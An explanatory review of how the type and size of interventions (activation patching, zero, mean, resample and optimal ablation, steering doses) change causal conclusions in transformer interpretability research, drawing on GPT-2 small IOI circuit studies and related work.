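# How the choice of intervention magnitude shapes causal claims in interpretability

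## What an intervention on a neural network tests

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the inside of a trained neural network to try to recover the algorithms it uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observing a network's weights and internal values from intervening on them, which means changing something inside the network and recording what happens to the output. Claims that a particular component causes a behaviour rest on interventions. Researchers have to choose where to make the change and how large to make it. The size can affect the conclusion, since a component may seem essential under a large change but seem to play no role under a smaller one.

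### Components and features

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

For each token position, the network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) gives the update at layer l as zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ, where z is the stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention block contains several heads, each of which assigns weights to the positions so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current one. The MLP works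 on one position at a time, and its hidden units are called neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and a stream of 768 numbers per position. An activation is the set of numbers that one of these components outputs for a given input.

Single neurons are awkward to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also study features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent concepts. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applies one to GPT-2 small, with 24,576 directions for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. A transcoder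 is similar but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. With both methods, the concept assigned to a feature is a hypothesis.

### The indirect object task

Many of the experiments use a small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit, a subnetwork of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads then turn attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over the copying when a researcher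 disables the regular ones.

### Replacement and addition

In causal inference, the do-operator denotes an intervention. The expression do(a := v) sets the activation a to the value v, regardless of what the earlier parts of the network would have computed, and the later parts then compute from that value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines this as a hard intervention, which replaces the rule that normally computes the variable with a constant. The constant might be zero, an average, or the activation from another prompt.

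The other common form of intervention is addition, which changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction and the coefficient α sets how far to move along it. Steering a model towards politeness or refusal usually works this way. Addition is not a hard intervention, because the new value still depends on the old one, but Geiger and colleagues include both in a broader class of interventions, which map the old rule for computing a value to a new one.

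Replacement and addition both displace the activation. Replacing an activation a with v moves it by v − a, and adding a scaled vector moves it by αv. If the replacement value is fixed, the displacement depends on the input, and is zero when the activation already equals v. Addition produces the same displacement on every input, but its size relative to the activation may vary. Descriptions such as "we ablated the head" and "we steered with coefficient 8" therefore omit how far the activation moved.

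Partial replacement shows how activation patching resembles steering. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) take an activation from a second prompt, the donor, and move the original activation a fraction α of the way towards it. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 1 the replacement is complete, and values outside that range extrapolate. The unit of α is the distance between two natural activations, whereas a steering coefficient is measured in lengths of the steering vector v, which the researcher may have scaled arbitrarily.

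Intervention experiments on neural networks have a large advantage over experiments in medicine. A researcher can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought this style of analysis to language models. The researcher also knows exactly how the activation was changed, though it is still uncertain what the result means.

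### Readouts

A model's output is a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, and an experiment has to reduce it to one number. IOI studies usually use the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Other studies use the log-probability of the right answer, which flattens out as the model nears certainty. Some use accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first.

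Different measures of performance can give quite different pictures of the same model. On the prompts of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, and found an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts of their own. The prompts account for part of the gap, since 42 of the 61 failures came from the 45 prompts in which the object being given was "the keys".

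Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other readouts. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a roughly linear function of that stream, so each component adds a roughly separate amount to the logit difference. Probabilities don't behave this way. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy misses every change that leaves the top answer in place. The logit difference can also mislead, which matters for large interventions. If the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, damage that pushes it towards uniform guessing narrows the gap and can look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several readouts, since the extra computation is trivial.

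### Direct and total effects

A component can affect the logits directly, through what it writes into the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. McGrath and colleagues compute the direct effect by passing the component's output straight through the network's final normalisation and output matrix, with the normalisation factor held at its original value. They compute the total effect by replacing the component's activation, letting all later layers recompute, and comparing the logits before and after.

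In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, because later layers partly made up for the loss. One would expect an important layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing the layer should also break whatever depends on it. Because the two effects can differ, a study that reports only one can rank components quite differently from a study that reports the other.

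The terms for effects are easy to confuse because papers use them differently. Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for the influence of a change in the input that bypasses the component, and "indirect effect" for the influence that passes through it. The "total effect" of a component in McGrath and colleagues' later work is closest to this indirect effect.

### Corrupting a component or restoring it

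Replacing an activation with one from another prompt is called activation patching. It can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not, such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names and no repeats. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour is restored.

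Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why corrupting components and restoring them give different results. If a behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, and restoring one brings the behaviour back.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this for IOI in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompt pairs. Restoring Name Mover Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first of all 144 heads by the first measure and twelfth by the second. By contrast, Duplicate Token Heads have a clear effect when corrupted and almost none when restored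 alone.

The gap between the two measures is an interaction: it records how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on it, the product of three factors:

|interaction| ≤ (distance the component moves) × (distance the rest of the stream moves) × (maximum curvature of the readout between the two states)

The choice of corrupted prompt fixes the distances for both noising and denoising, so it sets the magnitude before anyone chooses a coefficient. When the prompts differed in a single word, as in a test of subject–verb agreement, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996), but with the three-random-names version of IOI the correlation was 0.509.

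### What an average effect identifies

A result of this kind might support any of four claims about a component S and a behaviour B.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| S can influence B | Some change to S changes B |
| S is sufficient for B | S in its normal state brings about B even where the rest of the network would not |
| S is necessary for B | Without S's contribution, B fails |
| S is the mechanism the model normally uses | On ordinary inputs, the model arrives at B by way of S |

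Correlation alone does not support a causal claim. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature in GPT-2 small that was about 56 times as active on failed IOI prompts as on successful ones. The feature was labeled "cryptographic keys" and fired on the sentences about keys. If it caused the failures, removing it should have improved accuracy on those sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers out of 45 to two. This is evidence against the feature causing the failures, though it does not rule out every influence, since accuracy does not measure shifts in the logits that are too small to change an answer.

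Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask which claims a successful patching experiment establishes. They use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, the last being a statement about what would have happened in one particular case. Patching sits on the middle rung. With h for the activation of S, h̃ for its replacement, x for the prompt and y for the output, it shows that

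E[p(y | do(h := h̃), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where E is the average over the tested prompts. In words, this replacement shifts the output on average. That is the claim of influence, tied to one replacement and one set of prompts. An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions on different prompts. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that patching identifies a "sufficient" control handle, but what suffices in their sense is the intervention, and what it suffices for is a change in the output.

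Papers often claim more than their experiments show. Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and it judged that 53.5% used language stronger than the method could support. Typically, these claims described patching results as "the circuit" for a task. The figure is uncertain, because seven models that repeated the grading agreed only moderately, and it falls to 47% if one excuses phrases that may be mere convention. It also measures only how papers phrase their findings, so the findings themselves may be sound.

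Testing sufficiency requires a restoring (denoising) experiment, and even that tests a weaker claim than the textbook definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls S sufficient if B occurs when only S is active. In a denoising run, the whole network is active, and the restored activation includes everything that earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings "Nobel" forward, and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", although the neuron couldn't produce it in an ordinary run without the head.

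The claim about the normal mechanism is even harder to support. A patch can produce the expected output through components that are disconnected or dormant in the unmodified model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites this possibility as its reason for not treating causal success as proof of an interpretation. Adding v has the same problem. If refusals rise steadily with α, then v can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues claim no more than that, because v may mix several concepts and the model may never use that direction in the same way on its own.

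The sources disagree about necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step, but hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a given prompt and requires a model of what stays fixed. This requirement matters even for a network without random elements. Rerunning such a network on the same prompt with S altered gives an answer for any stated replacement, but "without S" does not state one. Joshi and colleagues define their own test of necessity with S set to zero, which is one of several possible replacements that each move the activation a different distance. The choice of replacement can therefore change whether a component counts as necessary.

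## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Researchers can use zero, an average activation, an activation from another prompt, or a constant found by optimisation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that papers often don't state explicitly which value they use or which inputs they average over.

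### What each method removes

Let a(x) be a component's activation on prompt x. Every method except zero ablation needs a reference distribution D, the inputs from which the researcher takes means or replacement activations. In the table, x′ is a random prompt from D, E is the average over such prompts, and L is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original model's.

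| Method | Replacement for a(x) | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The component's average and its variation |
| Mean ablation | μ = E[a(x′)] | The variation around the average |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), with x′ independent of x | The match between the activation and the prompt |
| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant v that minimises E[L] when a := v | Everything specific to the prompt, at the lowest possible loss |

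*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits a head's activation into an average and a deviation, a(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x), and resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with the deviation from another prompt. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, mean and resample ablation have no effect, but zero ablation may break the network.

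The same split gives the size of each intervention. Let σ² be the average squared length of δ(x). If the tested prompts come from D, the average squared distance that the activation moves is |μ|² + σ² under zero ablation, σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² under resample ablation. The mean gives the smallest average squared distance of any constant replacement. Zero ablation moves the activation much further than mean ablation does if μ is large compared with σ, but hardly any further if μ is close to zero.

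A small example shows how badly the methods can disagree. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the readout is |a − 5|, which is therefore always 1. Starting from a prompt where a = 6, the methods give:

| Method | New value of a | Distance moved | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 2 or 0 | 1 |
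| Optimal | 4 or 6 | 2 or 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation raises the readout, so the component seems to hold it down. Mean ablation lowers the readout, so the component seems to push it up. Under resample ablation the component seems irrelevant, and replacing it with an optimal constant does not increase the loss. All of these calculations are correct. The later computation needs a 4 or a 6 and works equally well with either, but the component never produces zero or the mean. The size of the change is a poor guide to its effect here, since moving the value by 1, from 4 or 6 to the mean, changes the readout, while moving it by 2, between 4 and 6, does not.

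The example also shows that mean and resample ablation can give different results, though people sometimes treat them as interchangeable. If f is the readout as a function of the activation, resampling over many draws estimates E[f(a(x′))], the average readout across replacements. Mean ablation computes f(E[a(x′)]), the readout at the average activation. These are 1 and 0 respectively in the example, but they agree when f is linear over the relevant range. A single resampled run takes no more compute than a mean-ablated one, but estimating the average readout takes many runs.

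Optimal ablation is the most recent of the four methods. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current prompt, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. Let g(v) be the expected loss when the activation is set to the constant v, and let a\* be the constant that minimizes g. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower expected loss than g(a\*). If a method draws its replacements at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of g over those draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. No formula gives a\* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would already be optimal if the output depended linearly on the activation, in the same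 way on every prompt, and the loss were squared distance.

Three other replacements appear in the literature. Gaussian noise added to an activation, or to the input embeddings, blurs information without removing all of it. Counterfactual ablation, which many papers also call resampling, replaces an activation with its value on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. The matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement still carries information about the original and the ablation is only partial. Peak ablation sets a unit to its most common value, which avoids using an average that the unit never takes.

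### The reference distribution

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference distribution D and preserve whatever is constant across it. The choice of D therefore determines what information is removed. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues took their means over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. These means preserve the sentence structure, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Means taken over ordinary web text would preserve much less of that structure, so the circuit would also have to supply some of it.

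The reference set for mean ablation can build in an assumption that is easy to overlook. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. It sets each ablated unit to its average over the last words of grammatical sentences only, so the unit holds a value typical of grammatical text. Mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units.

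Token positions also complicate ablation. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, but pool the late positions because IOI prompts differ in length. Otherwise, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation, which contains the information the ablation should remove. Resampling has a related problem when templates differ, because a replacement from another sentence may represent a different word from the one at that position. Li and Janson found resampling much less damaging than on IOI in a task with a single template, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

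The number of prompts used to compute a mean also affects the result. Wang and colleagues used only about seven examples per template, and Miller and colleagues later found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily as the reference set grows. Part of the reason may be that a mean over n random prompts lies at an average squared distance of σ²(1 + 1/n) from a new activation. This distance is 2σ² when n = 1, which is resample ablation, and approaches the σ² of an exact mean as n grows. Mean ablation with a small reference set therefore falls between the two.

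Even with an exact mean, mean ablation shifts activations by different amounts on different prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places mean ablation on a scale where +1 is the original activation and −1 is the activation on the matched opposite input. It finds that, for two Name Mover Heads, the mean-ablated values centre on 0 but vary widely across prompts.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may contradict the other activations so badly that later layers produce nonsense.

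Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the activation from the other input instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the original information, but the second also adds false information. Since a\* achieves its loss without carrying any information about the prompt, they attribute any additional loss under another total ablation to spoofing.

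To measure that additional loss in practice, they ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated output distribution departs from the original. They did not ablate the first token position, because its activations are the same for every prompt. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best earlier method when a good matched prompt exists.

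| Method | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation produced about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, resampling almost six times and mean ablation three times. Published effect sizes from different methods are therefore hard to compare even when the model, task and component are the same. The rankings are more stable than the sizes, but zero ablation's correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.590, so the two can still rank individual heads quite differently. The correlations measure only agreement with counterfactual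 ablation, which has its own spoofing problem.

### Findings that change with the method

Miller and colleagues asked whether such differences affect conclusions about circuits. A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's logit difference remains, a quantity called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with mean and resample ablation, ablating either whole components or only the connections between them, at either all token positions or only those outside the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%, meaning that the ablated model usually gave the correct name a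 larger logit advantage than the full model did.

A score of 87% suggests that the researchers found most of the circuit, whereas after a score below zero they would have looked for missing parts. Li and Janson found a similar reversal when they searched for better circuits automatically. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found IOI circuits with 84–85% lower loss and fewer connections than the one Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the original by only 29%. The hand-traced circuit therefore looks reasonably close to the best available under optimal ablation, but far from it under the other three methods.

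The sharpest change in a score came from a circuit for sports facts in Pythia-2.8B. Given a name such as Babe Ruth, the model has to say whether the person plays baseball, basketball or football. When Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation outside the circuit, accuracy fell to 0%. Guessing would have given 33%, and mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly that. The resampled activations always came from a player of a different sport, so they supplied evidence for a wrong answer, which is a very clear case of spoofing. The result doesn't refute the original work on the circuit, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to find every component involved.

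Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it is hard to say which ablation method identifies it correctly. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. One of its models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to the second attention layer carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection appear essential.

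Earlier researchers had used this model to test three algorithms that find circuits automatically. The algorithms used resampling, but the researchers treated the connections that matter under zero ablation as the correct answer, and none of the algorithms seemed to recover the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the connections that matter under resampling, and had all three ablate individual connections. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly. They had seemed to fail partly because the correct answer was defined using a different kind of ablation.

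The choice of ablation can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. Causal tracing is denoising applied to factual sentences in which only the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", is corrupted, usually with Gaussian noise. Li and Janson instead used an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL and restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, layers 30–34 recovered as much as 42.6% of the lost probability, while windows centred on layers 15–23 averaged 1.7%. With noise, the highest recovery was 20.2% and those middle windows averaged 7.0%. Recall therefore looked more concentrated in a few layers with the constant than with noise.

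In a May 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, zero and mean ablation of the same attention head had effects of opposite sign. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that fires on the second occurrence of a recently used word. In the test sequences, a pair of tokens A B was followed later by another A, after which the model should predict B. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6, which mattered most for the copying task overall, cut it by only 12%. These results suggested a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. But when the researcher replaced head 3's output with its mean over the same sequences, the feature's activation rose by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head changed it by no more than about 14%.

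The two methods agreed on a second feature in that layer, related to parallel phrasing, which fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6. The contrast held for three autoencoders trained from different random seeds, but it concerns one layer of one model, the effect sizes come from a single run, and the researcher did not try resampling. It shows that the sign can change, but not how often.

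### How often the methods agree

Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found closer agreement between methods, at least for zero and mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they zeroed its own circuit and the circuits of the other tasks, then repeated the experiment with mean ablation. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

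Their main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. Ablating one task's heads and MLPs hurt other tasks about as much as its own, while ablating neuron circuits had more task-specific effects. The size of the effects still varied with the method. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating one set of neuron circuits hurt its own task more than it hurt the others, by 17.9 percentage points with zero ablation and 29.3 with mean ablation. The use of accuracy as the measure may also explain some of the high agreement between methods, because once a model is reduced to guessing, a harsher method can't lower its accuracy much further.

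Other studies also found that different ablation methods had similar effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Replacing the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task with activations from matched prompts lowered accuracy by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics problems lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between data samples.

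The study of grammatical agreement compared zero and mean ablation in seven models. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, 0.766 in a Gemma model and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the average activations were close to zero, on the order of 0.0001 or less, so the two methods inserted almost the same value. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Much of the evidence that the methods disagree comes from GPT-2 small, so the gap may well be smaller in many newer models, which a researcher can check by measuring the average activation μ. A small μ does not make resampling agree with either method.

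In GPT-2 small, the choice of ablation method matters more for some questions than for others. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided the model into 24 groups of components and found that the first MLP ranked highest for factual recall under activation swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation. Finding the top group is an easy test, since a component with a very large effect will probably stand out under any method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a harder test, which was to find the backup heads in the IOI circuit by ablating heads one at a time. The score was the probability that a true backup head ranks above another head, so a random ranking would score 0.5. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691, matched Gaussian noise 0.699 and mean ablation 0.753. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) examined circuits in Llama models across languages and found that faithfulness scores varied more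 under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

The implementation of an ablation can matter more than the replacement value. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. To zero one head, the researcher has to zero its slice of the vector before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, which removes an arbitrary mixture of all the heads. A paper would describe both versions as zero-ablating each head, but on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.110 and their five most important heads did not overlap.

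### The dispute over a default

McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled method. Each replacement is an activation that the component actually produced, which rules out values like the 5 in the example above. But a real activation also carries information from the input that produced it. In the sports task that information was a wrong answer, so the circuit's score measured how well it could withstand misleading information. A real activation can also form an unrealistic combination with the activations around it.

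Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation because it separates the loss of information from the harm done by a bad replacement. This is a strong argument for using it to measure how much a component's information is worth to the model. It is weaker if the aim is to learn how the model normally works, because an optimised constant may produce the right output through mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has spare capacity of a related kind in its Backup Name Mover Heads.

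Their loss function measures how far the output moves from the model's original output, but not whether the change favors the right answer. Heads that support the right answer and heads that push against it therefore both register as important. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a signed metric, such as the logit difference.

Park and colleagues defend zero ablation for a narrower purpose, which is to test what happens to a model's mathematical ability when a group of heads is removed completely. They could not build a well-matched reference distribution because mathematical problems vary so much in length and content. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they mean-ablated five heads that had appeared during reasoning training and, separately, five heads from the original model. Both interventions lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to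 about 50. Because mean ablation hardly separated the two groups, they chose zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test. They do not call it the only correct method, and they read a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

The pilot is weak evidence for preferring zeros. It covers one model and one benchmark, and the two groups of heads may matter equally, in which case a method that separates them would be misleading. In the same model, zeroing a third group of heads, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to exactly zero, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a specific skill. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding group lowered no score by more than 2.4 points. Zero would be a natural "no information" signal in a network trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes components,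 but as Li and Janson point out, retraining a network this way changes the network under study.

Miller and colleagues reject a single default ablation. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only picks the right name once the model has settled on outputting a name. A stronger version of this view holds that any sufficiently clear question has one correct ablation, so a researcher who wants to rebuild a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. This seems the most defensible of the four positions, since each of the other three fits a particular question well. However, it requires researchers to state their question precisely enough to specify the reference distribution as well as the method.

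In the Gemma result, the 57% drop under zero ablation is relevant evidence on whether head 3 supplies anything that the repeated-word feature depends on, although general disruption could also have caused the drop. Mean ablation is better for testing whether head 3 sends the feature a signal when a word has been repeated, but every sequence used to compute the mean contained a repetition. A head that signals repetition in the same way each time could therefore have kept much of its signal in the average. Taking the mean over sequences without repetitions would remove that signal and could show whether the feature needs it.

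## A common scale for interventions, and pushing past zero

Ablation results are hard to compare without a common unit for how far each method moves an activation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* takes its unit from matched pairs of prompts. Models judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers identified one or two neurons that respond differently to true and false statements and strongly influence the model's answer. They then moved those neurons by controlled amounts, mainly to study how later components respond to an ablation.

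### From a matched pair to a dose

Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on prompt x and a(x′) its activation on the partner x′. The midpoint m represents what the two prompts have in common, and the contrast Δ what distinguishes them:

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2  and  Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Any replacement value v lies somewhere on the line through a(x) and a(x′). The dose λ gives its position on that line:

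v = m − (λ/2)Δ

Setting λ to +1 gives a(x), the original activation, and setting it to −1 gives a(x′), the activation on the partner. At λ = 0 the neuron sits at the midpoint and favours neither class. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan move an activation along this same line, a fraction α of the way to its donor, so λ = 1 − 2α. Putting zero at the midpoint makes it easier to see whether an intervention has weakened the distinction between the prompts or reversed it.

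Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its mean over the dataset is 2.2. Then the midpoint m is 2 and the contrast Δ is −2. Zero ablation has a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, and mean ablation has a dose of 2(2 − 2.2)/(−2) = +0.2. In a second pair, the activations are 2.1 and 1.9. The midpoint is still 2, but the contrast is −0.2, so the same two ablations have doses of −20 and +2. The table adds the doses for the partner prompts, where Δ has the opposite sign.

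| Activation on tested prompt | Activation on partner | Zero ablation: dose (distance moved) | Mean ablation: dose (distance moved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 (3) | +0.2 (0.8) |
| 1 | 3 | +2 (1) | −0.2 (1.2) |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | −20 (2.1) | +2 (0.1) |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | +20 (1.9) | −2 (0.3) |

In the first pair, zero ablation moves the true statement's activation past that of its false partner, which reverses the neuron's signal. It moves the false statement's activation from 1 to 0, further from that of the true statement, which strengthens the signal. A researcher who tested only true statements could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested only false statements.

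The two doses always cancel when the researcher tests both members of a pair, because a fixed replacement gives both prompts the same activation. Later components can no longer use this neuron to tell the prompts apart. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes more generally that a replacement that ignores the prompt's class can remove the difference between the classes and shift what they have in common, but can't reverse the difference. Reversing it requires a separate replacement value for each class.

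### Where the usual ablations land

Zero ablation has a dose of 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero. The midpoint is rarely zero for the neurons that carry the verdict.

Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference distribution contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for individual pairs. The largest dose in the experiments had a size of 5.1. If a fraction q of the reference distribution comes from the same class as the tested prompt, the average dose is 2q − 1, so an unbalanced distribution shifts the average away from zero. At q = 1 the average dose is +1, which on average leaves the class signal unchanged. The study of grammatical agreement that took its means over grammatical sentences only may have had this problem. To the extent that a unit signals grammaticality, mean-ablating it would have preserved that signal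 on grammatical sentences and reversed it on ungrammatical ones.

Resampling from a balanced set of matched prompts is roughly a coin toss between two doses. A donor from the same class gives a dose near +1, which changes little, and a donor from the other class gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap. If the doses were exactly +1 and −1, their variance would be 1. The measured variances ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 because activations also vary within each class. If the donors come from ordinary text instead, the average dose is 2(m − b)/Δ, where b is the neuron's mean activation on that text. When b is close to zero, resampling from ordinary text amounts to zero ablation with noise.

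In all three methods, the data determine the dose, and it differs from pair to pair. To get a particular dose, an experimenter has to calculate a separate replacement for every prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does this to test doses from +1 down to −7.

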